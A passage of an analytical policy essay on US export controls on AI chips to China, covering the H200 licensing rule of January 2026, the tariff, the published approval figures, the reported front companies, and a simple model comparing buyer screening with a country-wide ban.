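Huang also argued that lost revenue weakens American research, because chip companies pay for research out of sales. Zheng makes the same case for American exporters in general. So far, the evidence from Nvidia is against this. In the quarter to April 2026, with no Hopper sales to China, Nvidia spent $6.3 billion on research and development, 58% more than a year earlier. It also spent about $20 billion buying back shares, so it was presumably not short of money for research. Even if research spending had stayed at that quarter's 7.7% of revenue, losing $20 billion of sales a year would reduce it by only about $1.5 billion a year.

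The argument is stronger for companies without an AI boom to replace their Chinese customers, such as the average supplier in the New York Fed study. It is also stronger when applied to Chinese competitors. A billion dollars adds little to Nvidia's research budget but could matter a good deal to a young Chinese chip designer, and every Chinese engineer who learns to write software for Huawei's chips makes those chips easier for the next customer to adopt.

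Supporters of the limits reply that Beijing had already decided to replace American chips. The Congressional Research Service traces the policy to 2014, when the Chinese government set out to build a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. The Made in China 2025 plan followed a year later. On this view, whatever Washington did, Huawei would have received state support and Nvidia would eventually have lost its Chinese customers.

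Beijing already wanted Chinese companies to use domestic chips, but it could fund a chip factory more easily than it could persuade a company like Alibaba to use the factory's chips. Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia's chips in large quantities for a decade after the 2014 policy. The American limits gave private companies a commercial reason to try domestic chips, which Chinese planners had struggled to do.

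Supporters also reply that Huawei can take over Nvidia's customers only if it has chips to sell them, which seems to me the better reply to test. The limits on chipmaking equipment hold back Huawei's factories, and in December 2024 BIS added a country-wide limit on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The Congressional Research Service notes reports that China has pressed Washington to relax the memory limit, which suggests that Chinese factories can't yet make enough. Huawei's expected output for 2026 also looks small compared with that of its American competitors.

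Suppose Chinese companies want two million AI chips a year and Chinese factories can make 800,000. With no limits, Nvidia sells 1.5 million and Chinese makers sell 500,000. If Washington then stops Nvidia's sales, Chinese makers sell all 800,000. They gain 300,000 sales, a fifth of what Nvidia lost, and Chinese buyers go without the other 1.2 million chips.

The harm to Chinese civilian buyers and the help to Huawei partly trade off. If Huawei can fill an order, it gets the money and the buyer gets a chip; otherwise the buyer goes without. Critics who say the limits both deprive Chinese AI of chips and give Huawei the market can be right about different orders, but not about the same one. The balance may shift over time, because scarce chips sell at high prices and the profits can pay for new factories. How soon those factories open depends largely on whether the limits on chipmaking equipment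 hold.

### American limits or Chinese industrial policy?

The H20 comes close to a natural experiment. Chinese companies bought billions of dollars' worth while Nvidia could sell it freely, even though Beijing already wanted self-sufficiency. Washington stopped the sales in April 2025 and licensed some of them again in August, but Nvidia earned only about $60 million under those licences, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026). By then Chinese authorities had raised security concerns about the chip. American law can't be the whole explanation for sales that stayed low after Washington had approved them. (Nvidia has had similar doubts about whether Beijing will let in the newer H200.)

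The American limits may also be partly responsible for the Chinese policy that kept H20 sales low. Beijing had tolerated H20 purchases until Washington showed in April that it could cut them off overnight, which may have persuaded Chinese officials that relying on Nvidia was dangerous.

Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies that BIS listed lost American suppliers and took on more Chinese ones than unlisted companies did, while their total number of suppliers barely changed. Suppliers outside the United States also gained revenue, especially those in US-allied countries. Listed and unlisted companies were subject to the same national industrial policy, so the difference between them suggests that American controls speed up substitution. But Beijing may have given listed companies extra help, and the number of suppliers doesn't show whether the new ones were any good.

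Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues compared the change in American exports of controlled products to China with the change in exports to other countries from 2017 to 2021. American export statistics wouldn't work well for AI chips, because most of them ship directly from Taiwan. A researcher could instead compare AI chips with the ordinary chips used in cars and appliances, which Beijing also wants to make at home but Washington mostly doesn't restrict. If Chinese makers gained market share equally fast in both, the American limits would explain little of Huawei's rise.

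Order records would be the most useful evidence of why private Chinese companies chose Huawei's chips. If they did so while they could still legally buy a comparable Nvidia chip, and without pressure from officials, Huawei would be winning sales on merit or subsidised prices. If they switched only after a limit took effect, and Huawei had a long waiting list, the limit would be the likelier cause. Huawei and its customers have these records but little reason to publish them.

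## What happened when the US went back to approving individual Chinese buyers?

Under the country-wide limit of October 2022, BIS could still license sales to particular Chinese buyers, but it planned to refuse nearly all applications. In 2025 and 2026 it began to approve some. Sellers still need a licence for every powerful AI chip they send to China, so officials see the buyer's name and the quantity before anything ships. The old military end-use rule let a seller ship without a licence unless it knew of a military connection. If that system failed mainly because companies had to work out which buyers had military ties, the new one should work better.

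The return to approving individual buyers began with the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, which had needed a licence since April 2025. In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the US government 15% of the proceeds. Nvidia earned only roughly $60 million under those licences, 15% of which would be $9 million. The H20 is a poor test of screening buyers because the argument was mostly about whether to sell the chip at all.

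### The rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to "approved customers" in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which it announced on 13 January and published two days later. BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar or weaker chips.

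To qualify, a chip must have a processing score below 21,000, more than four times the score at which the 2022 controls applied, and must stay under a limit on how fast it can exchange data with its memory. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain barred. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. That should prevent a repeat of the A800, because a chip designed later to fall just under the limits wouldn't qualify.

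The seller must then meet a list of conditions, which the law firm ArentFox Schiff sets out. BIS reviews the evidence and decides, but others supply nearly all of it.

| Condition | Who vouches for it | Where the facts are |
|---|---|---|
| Exports won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers | The seller, with supporting data | Order books of the seller and its manufacturers |
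| Exports stay within 50% of what the seller ships for use in the United States | The seller, with shipping figures | The seller's accounts |
| The chips have the stated performance and are secure | An American testing laboratory | The chips, while they are in the United States |
| The buyer checks its own customers | The buyer, through the seller | The buyer's records in China |
| BIS knows who will use the chips remotely | The seller, with a list of expected users | The buyer's customer accounts |
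| The site is physically secure | The seller, with a description | The buyer's data centre |
| No military or weapons use | The seller, by confirming it | The buyer's machines and contracts in China |

BIS could check the first three conditions from within the United States. The other four concern what happens in China, where the seller relies largely on what the buyer says.

The supply condition addresses an objection that has little to do with the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argued that every chip Nvidia sells to China is one fewer for American companies and shrinks the American lead in AI, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). He would presumably object even if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could identify every military buyer. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, took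 the opposite view in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

The 50% cap counts total processing power, so a seller can't get around it by sending fewer but stronger chips. If a company made only H200s and had shipped a million to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The cap doesn't depend on who the buyer is, so a buyer can't evade it by lying about its army contracts.

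The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, relevant expertise and no financial stake in the company receiving the chips. It reviews every shipment before export, which could catch a seller trying to ship more powerful chips than its licence allows, but the laboratory cannot find out who will use the chips.

The conditions on remote users are new and are the most ambitious part of the rule. If Alibaba orders 10,000 H200s for its cloud-computing business, it has to describe how it keeps military users off the chips. Nvidia sends that description to BIS, along with a list of the remote users Alibaba expects in China, Russia, Iran and several other places. But the list is drawn up before the chips ship, so it can't include customers who sign up a year later.

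Nvidia must also verify that Alibaba won't transfer the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models trained on the chips to anyone it hasn't disclosed, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba also may not let military users have any algorithm trained on the chips. These conditions address a real problem, because army laboratories have asked for Alibaba's models. Taken literally, though, they are hard to reconcile with Alibaba's practice of publishing models for anyone to download, since nobody can control who copies a model once it is on the internet.

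The seller of 2,000 H200s to the invented hospital-scan company couldn't honestly give the assurance about military use if it knew that the company ran its drone software in the same data centre. But if the company kept quiet about its army contract, the seller might well give the assurance in good faith. The old rule had the same weakness, though BIS now looks at the order too.

### A tariff instead of a fee

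Trump wanted the government to get 25% of the revenue from H200 sales, but the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging fees for licence applications. ArentFox Schiff suggests that the government may have used a tariff to avoid this ban. The White House imposed the tariff on 14 January in a proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The 25% rate applies only to certain advanced chips not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026).

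TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so an American import tariff wouldn't normally apply to a chip shipped directly to China. But BIS offered case-by-case review only for exports from the United States and kept the presumption of denial for shipments from anywhere else. An H200 for Tencent therefore goes from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays the tariff and the laboratory tests the chip, and then to China. The tariff on a $30,000 chip is $7,500. Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that the importer can't claim it back when the chip leaves the country.

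The detour makes testing easier, but it also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. In 2022, refusing a license cost the Treasury nothing directly. A licensing officer probably doesn't think much about tariff revenue, but the people who set licensing policy might.

### Nearly 880,000 approvals

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish some of the normally confidential licence records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

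BIS had approved about 26% of the chips requested between December 2025 and May 2026. Some applications for the other 74% may still have been waiting for a decision, so BIS had not necessarily judged all of those chips too dangerous. The table combines figures from EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) with those in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

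| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Chips approved | Reported to be on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 150,000 | – |
| Tencent | 150,000 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Yes |
| DiDi | 75,000 | – |
| Kuaishou | 75,000 | – |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Yes |
| BYD | 4,000 | Yes |
| Others | about 308,000 | – |

Nvidia got approval to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD got approval to sell 75,000 each to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The identical amounts look more like a standard limit for large buyers than an estimate of how risky each one is, although the companies may have applied for the same amount.

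The four companies on the Pentagon's list account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. BIS didn't necessarily break its own rule by approving them. The list doesn't restrict exports, and the law behind it covers both arms makers and companies that contribute to China's defence industry through military-civil fusion. The Pentagon also added some of the buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr, which cites Bloomberg Law.

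Even so, one department publicly calls Tencent a Chinese military company, while another has accepted an assurance that Tencent's chips won't serve the military. Both could be right if Tencent does some work that helps the armed forces but doesn't use these chips for it. The approval would then depend on separating military from civilian work within a single company, which is harder than separating military companies from civilian ones.

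### New Matrix and Maginfra

The strongest criticism of BIS's checks concerns much less famous companies. Early in 2026 the US government allowed a Chinese company called New Matrix to build H200s into AI servers. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), the Turkish version of a New York Times article, describes a visit to the company's registered address in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing. The reporters found an empty grey shell with wires hanging from the ceiling where the lights should have been, and the building's directory didn't list the company.

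New Matrix was 17 months old in November 2026, so it was founded about seven months before BIS wrote the rule. Company records link its owners to Wise Road, an investment fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024. 彭 reported in *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (2026) that two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies connected with the fund, but noted that the government had not confirmed this.

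The second company, Maginfra, also had an empty office at its address. It shares patents and staff with Inspur, a server maker that Washington blacklisted in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military, according to HardverFokusz's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026). HardverFokusz reports that about two dozen companies received licenses and that a third company, Zhejiang Yindun, also has links to military suppliers.

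Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, worried that "neither the Commerce Department or Nvidia is doing the due diligence needed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. The House committee said Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales.

None of this proves that any chips were diverted. Companies in many countries register at addresses where nobody works, and a link between owners can be innocent. AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026) notes that the reports on New Matrix don't give a number of chips, so the company may have received few or none. Officials may have asked about the office and received a satisfactory explanation.

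But the reporters found the warning signs simply by checking company records and going to the address. Before 2022, an American seller could have missed those signs and made the sale without officials ever hearing of it, whereas here the government reviewed New Matrix and approved it. The suspension of the Affiliates rule doesn't explain the approval, because BIS could have refused the application however much of New Matrix the fund owned.

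New Matrix, a server assembler, also poses a harder problem than Tencent. Tencent wants the chips for its own data centres, but New Matrix would build them into servers for somebody else, so BIS has to trust both the company and its account of where the servers will go. The resellers who supplied the army in 2020 posed much the same difficulty.

### Why so few chips arrived

The committee's tables, dated 11 May 2026, list the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped". In mid-May, TechRepublic, citing Reuters, reported that about ten companies had approval but none had received a chip. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that BIS had licensed more buyers by July, but deliveries were still negligible. Kessler told Congress the same week that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China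 remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

The American conditions caused some of the delay. Nvidia had to show it had enough stock for American customers, and buyers had to show they had adequate security procedures. But by the summer Beijing was the larger obstacle. Chinese officials didn't want their companies to depend on American chips again, and they feared somebody might tamper with the chips during the detour through the United States that let Washington collect its 25%.

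In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import the first H200s under its own case-by-case licences. Most of the chips the US had approved for each company had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could have limited quantities for training models, but wanted them to prefer Chinese chips for running the models. Beijing's approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, less than a quarter of what BIS had approved by May.

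By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending approval to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Both figures come from anonymous sources in a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

Nvidia's sales figures provide a rough check. It sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In the previous quarter, H200 sales to China had been less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. At $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 H200s, which fits the report of several companies with 10,000 each. But the estimated 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion, so either Nvidia hadn't yet recorded most of the Hong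 Kong stock as sold, or the estimate is too high.

American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so for BIS an H200 in a Hong Kong warehouse has already been exported to China, even if it hasn't reached the mainland. Three of the people who spoke to Reuters said that small quantities of the chips had gone to the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. These routes may have been meant only to get around Beijing's import limits, but each extra intermediary makes it harder for BIS to know whether the approved buyer ended up with the chips.

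On 17 November Colette Kress, who had just replaced Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive on an interim basis, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She didn't say why or whether the halt was permanent. Harvey Jones, the chair of Nvidia's board, said that "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). His remark could apply to either the US or the Chinese government.

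Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the export rules allow, worth more than $35 billion at list price. The H200 licences were therefore only one way for approved buyers to get American computing power, and perhaps not the largest by value.

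### How good was the screening?

The government had more information than before 2022 because it now received requests that covered millions of chips and named the buyers. It also had only about two dozen approved companies to check. At the 2024 rate of 174 checks a year in China and Hong Kong, BIS could visit each company twice a year and still have most of its visits left for other goods. If Beijing consented, these visits could at least establish whether New Matrix had a factory.

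So the doubtful approvals suggest that BIS screened badly in a few cases, even with few buyers, detailed paperwork and strong political interest. They don't show that screening is impossible, but they give reason to doubt that BIS could screen hundreds of smaller companies. It hasn't had to try that, since the smallest buyer in the table, BYD, is one of the world's largest carmakers. A hospital that wants 20 chips would need a seller willing to go through the certification process for a small sale.

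We don't know how often the screening fails. If New Matrix, Maginfra and Zhejiang Yindun were all fronts for the military, they would make up about one in eight approved companies. But nobody has shown that any of them is a front, and reporters look hardest at companies that seem suspicious. We also don't know how many harmless buyers BIS turned away, because the published totals don't separate refusals from pending applications. Without both numbers, we can't say whether BIS is better than American sellers were at telling military buyers from civilian ones.

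The lack of proven diversion also means little so far. The first H200s entered the mainland in August 2026, and perhaps a tenth of the approved number had been sold by late October. Beijing's import limits kept sales low, so the small deliveries are not evidence that the American conditions worked.

BIS could make diverted chips much easier to trace. Every licensed chip has to pass through an American laboratory, which could record its serial number and licence. If an H200 later turned up in an army server, investigators could tell whether BIS had approved the sale and which buyer had lost control of the chip.

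## When is a limit on a whole country better than screening its buyers?

Chips reach the Chinese military by different routes under the two systems. Under screening, some of the army's suppliers order chips and pass the check, and some genuine civilian buyers later hand their chips on. Under a country-wide limit nobody in China can buy the chips openly, so the army depends on its share of what smugglers bring in. The limit also costs the sales to civilian buyers, most of which screening would have allowed. As a small model:

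- Leakage under screening = chips in military orders that pass the check + civilian chips that buyers later divert
- Leakage under a country-wide limit = smuggled chips × the military's share of them
- Cost of the limit = civilian sales lost

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Chinese buyers order 1,000,000 AI chips in a year, and 20,000 of those orders come from buyers with military links. Screening stops 80% of the 20,000, so these buyers still get 4,000 chips. Civilian buyers get the other 980,000, but 1% of those (9,800) later end up with the military. In total, 13,800 chips reach the military or buyers linked to it.

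Better screening of buyers can stop only the first 4,000 chips. Even if BIS caught every front company and army supplier, the other 9,800 would still reach the military, because their buyers were civilian when they ordered. Cutting the diversion rate from 1% to 0.5% would keep 4,900 chips from the military, more than perfect screening would.

Perfect screening would probably cut leakage by fewer than 4,000 chips, because an army supplier that fails the check still wants chips and may look for diverted ones. In the example, screening stops military-linked buyers from getting 16,000 chips directly, and the military gets 9,800 through diversion, about 61% as many. If perfect screening stopped all 20,000 and the military again made up 61% of the shortfall, diversion would rise to 12,250 and total leakage would fall by only 1,550 chips.

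Now suppose that Washington limits chip sales to all of China, smugglers bring in 100,000 chips, and the military gets 5% of them, or 5,000 chips.

| Civilian chips diverted | Leakage under screening | Leakage if screening catches every military order | Leakage under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,980 | 980 | 5,000 |
| 0.5% | 8,900 | 4,900 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 13,800 | 9,800 | 5,000 |
| 1.5% | 18,700 | 14,700 | 5,000 |

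At a diversion rate of 0.1%, the two systems leak almost the same number of chips, so the limit gives up most of the civilian market with no security benefit. At 1%, the limit keeps 8,800 chips from the military. But Chinese civilians get 95,000 smuggled chips instead of 970,200 legal ones, so they lose about 99 chips for every one the military loses.

The result is just as sensitive to smuggling. At a military share of 5%, the limit leaks more than screening does once smugglers bring in over 276,000 chips a year. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told a Senate committee about an independent estimate of all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million chips, measured in H100s, with a median of about 660,000 (Feith, 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). Spread over three years, the median is 220,000 a year, which is below the threshold,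 and 5% of that is 11,000. The low end of the range gives about 4,800 and the high end about 26,700, nearly twice the leakage under screening.

The high end is plausible. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips. But nobody has published a good estimate of the military's share, and it could be far below 5%, since China's AI companies want so many chips.

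Supporters of the limit object to counting chips like this. FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026) quotes Craig Singleton, a former American diplomat, who said at a briefing by an advocacy group that Congress should ask whether controls create "strategic friction for Beijing and strategic time for the U.S." The model does leave out delays and higher prices. But almost any control creates some friction, so this test needs a figure for how much time the United States gains. Singleton and his fellow speaker also argued that China wouldn't need smugglers if it could buy openly. That's true, but it doesn't show whether smugglers meet 10% of Chinese demand or 90%.

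According to an opinion piece in The Washington Times, legal sales of older chips would give buyers less reason to smuggle. If so, a stricter limit leads to more smuggling, which makes the limit less effective. The effect is probably weaker for the newest chips, because a company that wants Blackwells may keep smuggling them even if it can buy H200s.

### A few hundred chips or a country's computing power

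The PLA asked for 97 AI chips in public contracts from 2020, and most of its later requests were also small. If it needs 500 chips a year, every figure in the table, whether for screening or the country-wide limit, exceeds that need. Smuggling would have to fall by over 90% before the PLA ran short. Neither system can cut off a buyer that needs so few chips, although either can make it pay more or wait longer.

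A military that wants 20,000 chips in one building is easier to stop under either system, unless the building belongs to a civilian company that quietly does army work. A country-wide limit then works better, because screening would require finding out what the company's computers were doing.

The military can also benefit from chips that never leak, through the civilian models trained on them. McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable AI models. In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui province asked for a cyberwarfare training system that would work with DeepSeek's models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". None of DeepSeek's chips count as leakage in the formulas, because they stayed with the civilian company that bought them.

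If this is how the PLA gains most from American chips, the total number entering China matters far more than the comparison between 13,800 and 5,000. In the example, that total is 984,000 under screening and 100,000 under the limit. Identifying the buyers no longer helps, because civilian chips count towards the total as much as military ones.

American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, which calls for a complete ban, says fusion and AI's dual-use nature together make the line between civilian and military "effectively meaningless". The dual-use argument is the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on how far fusion has gone.

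CNAS (2026) estimated that the January rule could let in chips with roughly twice the computing capacity that Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. Legal sales on that scale would triple China's new supply of computing power for the year, but they would matter much less if Chinese factories made ten times as many chips.

The value of the limit also depends on how much better models get with more computing power. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argued in February that AI progress had levelled off, which would make the strictest controls hard to justify. By April that premise was out of date, because Anthropic had unveiled Mythos, a model with new abilities to find weaknesses in software. The same reasoning implies that the faster AI improves with computing power, the more a country-wide limit can achieve.

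### Ryan Fedasiuk in 2022 and 2026

*Silicon Twist*, a 2022 CSET study, proposed controlling chips by their technical features and having officials review the buyers. Its lead author, Ryan Fedasiuk, told FedScoop that such rules would give the Commerce Department "much more latitude to act at its own initiative". At best, the proposal would keep chips from the Chinese army's suppliers without cutting off civilian buyers or alienating the countries that make the chips.

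By April 2026 Fedasiuk was much less willing to sell. He said at the briefing where Singleton spoke that it was "a fool's errand" to sell China's AI laboratories the computing power they need to train better models. That month, in AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), he and Julia Torres also proposed a country-wide presumption of denial for advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. They argued that the Entity List leaves unlisted Chinese companies free to buy these machines, and that BIS should regulate a machine by what it can produce rather than by the buyer's stated use.

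These positions are fairly easy to reconcile. In 2022 Fedasiuk was studying how the PLA gets chips, so catching military buyers was central. In 2026 he was worried about the computing power of Chinese AI laboratories, which checking for army contracts wouldn't reduce. CSET had also warned about lost sales, but by 2026 Fedasiuk and Singleton could argue that other customers would buy every chip that suppliers could make.

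Lithography machines also suit a country-wide limit better than GPUs do. Each machine costs many millions of dollars and needs specialist maintenance about every six months, so it is hard to smuggle. A machine sold for making ordinary chips can also print AI chips if engineers run the silicon through it several times. Fedasiuk and Torres accept that their plan would reduce sales for the Dutch manufacturer ASML, strain relations with the Netherlands and probably provoke Chinese retaliation.

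### The case for refusing nearly everyone

Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes the strongest case against approving individual buyers. He concludes in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that no policy can allow large sales, work in practice, be enforceable and protect national security at the same time. The January rule asks sellers to certify that Chinese customers will keep the PLA from using their chips, but BIS has few ways to prove that a seller knew its certificate was false. By this reasoning, Washington should refuse all AI chip sales to China.

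A think tank brief, IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, supports McGuire on enforcement. American exporters can't confirm where chips are once they enter China, or make sure that Chinese cloud companies turn away forbidden users. In the model, the diversion rate may therefore be high without anyone in Washington knowing. But a complete ban also has enforcement problems, from smugglers rather than certificates, so it also fails if the standard is that the PLA gets no chips.

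McGuire's argument about quantities is stronger. He estimates that a million H200s would increase the computing power China installs in 2026 by 250%, compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. Applying the same 50% cap to Nvidia's newer GB300 could permit 2.5 million sales in 2027 and an increase of over 1,000%. The rule could allow this many chips, but so far Beijing has let in far fewer.

Feith puts even more emphasis on total computing power. He cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, and he wants Congress to protect that lead with rules on chips, cloud rentals and manufacturing equipment. He thinks a limit can keep out a lot of computing power even if some chips are smuggled past it. The number of chips approved for legal sale supports this view, even though he says smuggled chips supply about a third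 of China's computing power. BIS approved 879,868 H200s and similar chips in about six months, more than the median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so legal sales could easily add more computing power than smuggling.

Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity expert, wants the US to grant no licences for advanced AI chips to China and to tighten its rules on military buyers. The tighter rules make sense for chips below the limit, which China's army could otherwise buy freely.

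### The case for targeted controls

The think tank ITIF (2025) agrees that the US should keep advanced AI chips out of China's military systems, but says blocking a chip as weak as the H20 went too far and created openings for Chinese competitors. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) adds that Beijing mainly wants to support its own chip companies, and that the American ban had been helping it do so.

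There is also a security argument for selling chips to China. Foreign Policy's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023) argued that Washington should keep China dependent on American technology so that it could cut off supplies when it really needed to. If Chinese AI companies built everything on Nvidia's chips, the threat of a cut-off might restrain Beijing in a crisis, but a ban would give up that threat immediately. On this view, a country-wide limit would reduce American influence over China as well as sales.

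This argument seems weaker now than it did in January 2023. A cut-off doesn't remove the chips China already has, which last several years, and Beijing's hold-up of H200 imports has shown that it won't let its companies depend freely on Nvidia. Feith also points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American export controls, so it might have pursued its own chips anyway.

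CSIS's *Export Controls* opposes expanding the controls further and says they led China to speed up its drive for self-sufficiency. Kumar's *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025) makes the stronger claim in its title. But FDD Action reports that Huawei shipped about 800,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2025, while Nvidia shipped about five million of its much more powerful Blackwells. China's military may not need Nvidia chips for small tasks, but the country's AI industry is still short of chips.

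### Designs between the two

Few people in this debate want unlimited sales to every civilian buyer or a ban on every chip. Policies between these two extremes change different parts of the model.

| Design | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Performance threshold | The number of civilian sales lost, and the power of the chips that China can buy | The quantity of weaker chips |
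| Approved-buyer list | The share of military orders that pass the check | Most later diversion |
| Volume cap | The total number of chips sold | Who uses them |
| Chip location check | Physical diversion and smuggling | Use over the internet |
| Common rules with allies | Smuggling routes and replacements from other countries | Chinese production |

A country-wide limit with a performance threshold blocks fewer sales because it still allows weaker chips. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) propose setting the threshold at the level of the best chips that China can make in quantity, not a fixed distance behind the American frontier. By their figures, the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, so it would exceed the threshold. Under this rule, American companies could compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers better chips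 than they already have. But as long as Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, American chips of the same strength would add to China's total supply instead of replacing Huawei's chips.

An approved-buyer list mainly improves the first part of the screening formula. If BIS checked a few dozen large companies thoroughly and stopped 95% of the military orders, only 1,000 chips in the example would pass the check instead of 4,000. Favouring companies that use the chips themselves over server assemblers might also reduce diversion a little. Small civilian buyers would bear much of the burden.

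Volume caps limit total computing power directly. Suppose Washington allows a quarter of the million chips, with the same mix of buyers, and smuggling falls by a quarter because some buyers can now buy legally. Legal sales then leak 3,450 chips and smuggling leaks 3,750. The total of 7,200 falls between the totals for the two systems, as does the number of civilian sales lost. The January rule has a cap of this kind. IAPS estimated that it would allow about 890,000 chips, close to the number that BIS approved by May, so the cap may have affected the total more than the checks on buyers did. The remote-access rule of November 2026 also has a kind of cap, a threshold for rentals that is the same whether or not a customer has army contracts.

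Phillips-Robins and Tan think that cap is too generous and propose limiting sales so that total American computing power stays about eight or nine times China's. They estimate that the present ratio is between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1.

Either version requires measuring China's computing power. Say the United States has 100 units and officials think China has 10. A ratio of 8 to 1 would allow sales of 2.5 more units to China. If the officials have missed 2.5 units of smuggled chips, those sales bring China to 15 and the ratio falls to 6.7 to 1. Mistakes on this scale are quite possible. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis said about 800,000. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest choosing a cautious ratio if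 Washington is more worried about selling too much than about losing sales.

Location checks address diversion, which buyer lists and caps do little to prevent. For example, a chip could respond to signals from computers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away the chip was. Feith supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require chipmakers to build in ways to detect diversion, and American Compass also wants mandatory location checks. If location checks halved smuggling in the example, leakage under the limit would fall from 5,000 chips to 2,500. They would work best for a chip that was supposed to stay in Malaysia but turned up in Shenzhen, and they wouldn't detect an army laboratory remotely using a chip that was where its owner said it was.

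Common rules with allies make it harder for China to buy elsewhere. American law already reaches most advanced AI chips through the foreign direct product rule, so differences between American and allied rules matter more for chipmaking equipment. McGuire (2025) found in *Protecting the Foundation* that companies in allied countries had taken over some of the business that American toolmakers had to give up. China's most advanced chip factory, SMIC South, kept getting allied equipment and maintenance after losing all American supplies. Allen and Goldston found that allies often have nothing like the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule, so many would have to change their laws to match the American rules. CNAS (2023) warned that without similar controls elsewhere, America's hold on the technology would weaken over time.

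Companies can break export controls even when their governments have agreed on what to restrict. During the Cold War, the United States and its partners restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts how Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke its rules by selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machines. The Soviets used them to make quieter propellers, which made their submarines much harder for NATO to track. A few machines were enough because each could keep making propellers for years, and a lithography machine in a Chinese factory can likewise keep making chips.
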